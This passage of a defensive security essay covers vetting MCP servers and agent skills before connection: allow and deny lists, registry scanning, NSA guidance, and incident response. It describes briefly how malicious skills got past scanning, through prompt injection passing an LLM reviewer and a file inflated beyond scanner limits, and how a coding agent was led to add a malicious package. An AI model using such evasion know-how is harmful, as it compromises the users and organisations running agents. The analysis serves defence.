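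Whether this matters depends on how people discover attacks. A company that scans every new npm package will find some malicious ones even if nobody installs them, and a wait gives it time to do so. But if discovery depends on a victim noticing a problem, someone has to install the release first. Someone found the XZ Utils backdoor, for example, because a system was running slower than expected. Suppose an attack usually comes to light two days after people start using the release. If everyone waits seven days, it comes to light on day nine, and the wait has protected no one.

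### Blocklists and approved lists

A default-allow gate starts anything that isn't on a blocklist. It rarely interrupts legitimate work, but it can't stop an attack that nobody has reported. A default-deny gate starts only what is on an approved list, so an attack has to get past a reviewer first.

Suppose a company's agents ask for 1,000 different artifacts in a year, of which 200 are already on the approved list. Two of the other 800 are malicious, and one of those two is on the blocklist before an agent asks for it. With default-allow, the company makes one malicious connection and spends no time on reviews. With default-deny, reviewers have to examine all 800, which takes 400 hours at half an hour each. If they catch 90% of malicious artifacts, the company can expect 0.2 malicious connections.

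Default-allow with a waiting period is probably good enough for a server that reads public weather data, but the review is worth the time for one that handles email, payments or source code. An approved list also limits agents that look for new tools on their own. These agents don't get bored or suspicious, and they may request far more artifacts than their users would.

Companies can save some of this work by starting from a list that someone else maintains. Docker (2025) ties each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a specific Git commit, so users can tell which source code it came from. FINOS, an open-source organisation for the financial industry, has published a control that limits agents to approved MCP servers with verified integrity.

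A gate shouldn't approve an artifact just because its origin is verified. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, within six minutes. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) reports that the attackers used the project's own build system, so the packages had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built.

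Maryland's rules for state employees, set out in *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026), apply default-deny. Staff may use only servers from the state security office's own registry, and the office must approve every server before anyone connects it to an internal system. It checks that the publisher has a good reputation, the code is signed, and the server requests as few permissions as possible. It also reviews known flaws and recent disclosures.

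These rules would have stopped a casual installation of postmark-mcp, but they are weaker against an approved server that turns malicious. Their criteria don't explicitly include checking the code for hostile behaviour. They require a new review when a server gains certain abilities, such as when a read-only server adds a tool for sending or deleting things. A hidden recipient in an existing email tool wouldn't trigger a review because it adds no new ability. Staff are also supposed to update server packages promptly, which is how the malicious code would arrive. Approving exact versions would address this but require more reviews.

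### What registries and standards require

ClawHub has scanned every new skill with VirusTotal since February 2026. It first looks up the bundle's hash. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the bundle, ClawHub uploads all of it, and a language model reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the model finds it benign, adds a warning if it seems suspicious and blocks the download if it seems malicious. It rescans all active skills every day, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

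Suspicious skills stay available, so the user still has to decide whether to use them. The scan starts only after publication, so people may be able to download a new skill before the result arrives. OpenClaw warns that scanning is "not a silver bullet" and that a carefully written prompt injection may pass. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. One was too big for the scanners to process because its author had inflated it. A gate should treat a file that is too big to scan as unexamined, and probably as suspicious if there is no reason for its size.

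The official MCP Registry requires much less. Its *terms of service* forbid publishers to share malicious code, and its *moderation policy* commits it to removing malware "regardless of intentions", including researchers' test samples. It keeps servers with known vulnerabilities. Its documentation advises makers of host applications to take their data from other catalogues, which may add their own security checks, instead of directly from the official registry. A host that uses the official registry directly gets a list that nobody has scanned.

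The NSA released its guidance on May 20, 2026. It consists of recommendations, so organisations can ignore them. Several concern the moment before connection:

- choose servers that someone still maintains
- apply the organisation's strictest code audit to MCP projects, if it audits code at all
- run servers locally where possible, and list them in an internal registry
- be careful with agents that discover tools by themselves, unless something verifies where the tools come from
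- keep an inventory of all servers and their versions, and scan the network for unauthorised ones

The NSA also recommends subscribing to security feeds and threat intelligence, but mainly to learn about vulnerabilities. It doesn't explain how to block a malicious server that has no CVE number. It also suggests using the "MCP Registry service" for internal servers, but the official registry doesn't accept private servers, and its maintainers say that its software isn't designed for others to host. So an organisation has to build or buy its own registry, which can use the same interface.

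AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. According to Vuksan, it treats scanning model files for malicious payloads as supplemental, not required, and its checks on vendors stop at the company that provides the model. Vuksan's employer sells such scanning, but CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* similarly describes the vendor checks as covering "foundation and upstream model providers". A company could apparently meet these two parts without examining the publisher of any skill or MCP server. Other parts may still limit what those artifacts can do, but a customer shouldn't read the certificate as evidence that anyone has inspected them.

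### When the verdict arrives after connection

Some verdicts will come after the gate has already allowed the item, so the gate should log everything it allows, with hashes, and compare each new verdict with that log. Otherwise the company learns that a package was malicious but not which of its machines ran it.

The first step is to stop the server and remove it from the host's configuration on every affected machine, because many hosts would otherwise restart it at the next launch. Deleting its files straight away is a mistake because investigators need them. Under Maryland's rules, staff must disconnect the server, preserve the logs and configuration files, and report to the state's security centre within an hour. They must not investigate or repair anything themselves.

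The next step is to use a different machine to revoke every token and replace every password that the artifact could have read. It's safest to assume that the thief already has them. The fake exchange tools in the MIOU operation fetched their payload about 18 seconds after starting, so even a verdict that arrives within minutes may be too late to protect the credentials.

Investigators then look for what the artifact left behind. SmartLoader, for example, creates scheduled tasks that survive the removal of the fake server. The agent may also have added a malicious package to its projects, as a coding agent did to a trading project in the PromptMink campaign, so investigators need to search the projects the agent edited.

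When a server is remote, the user's own logs may be the only evidence of what the server received. The NSA recommends recording the exact inputs of every tool call, and these would show which emails or documents the agent sent. The logs can contain secrets, so they need protection.

A verdict of "suspicious" calls for a milder response. Suspending the server while someone examines it takes little effort. Replacing every credential can take days, so it can usually wait until the examination is finished, unless the logs show that the artifact read credentials or contacted an address it did not need.
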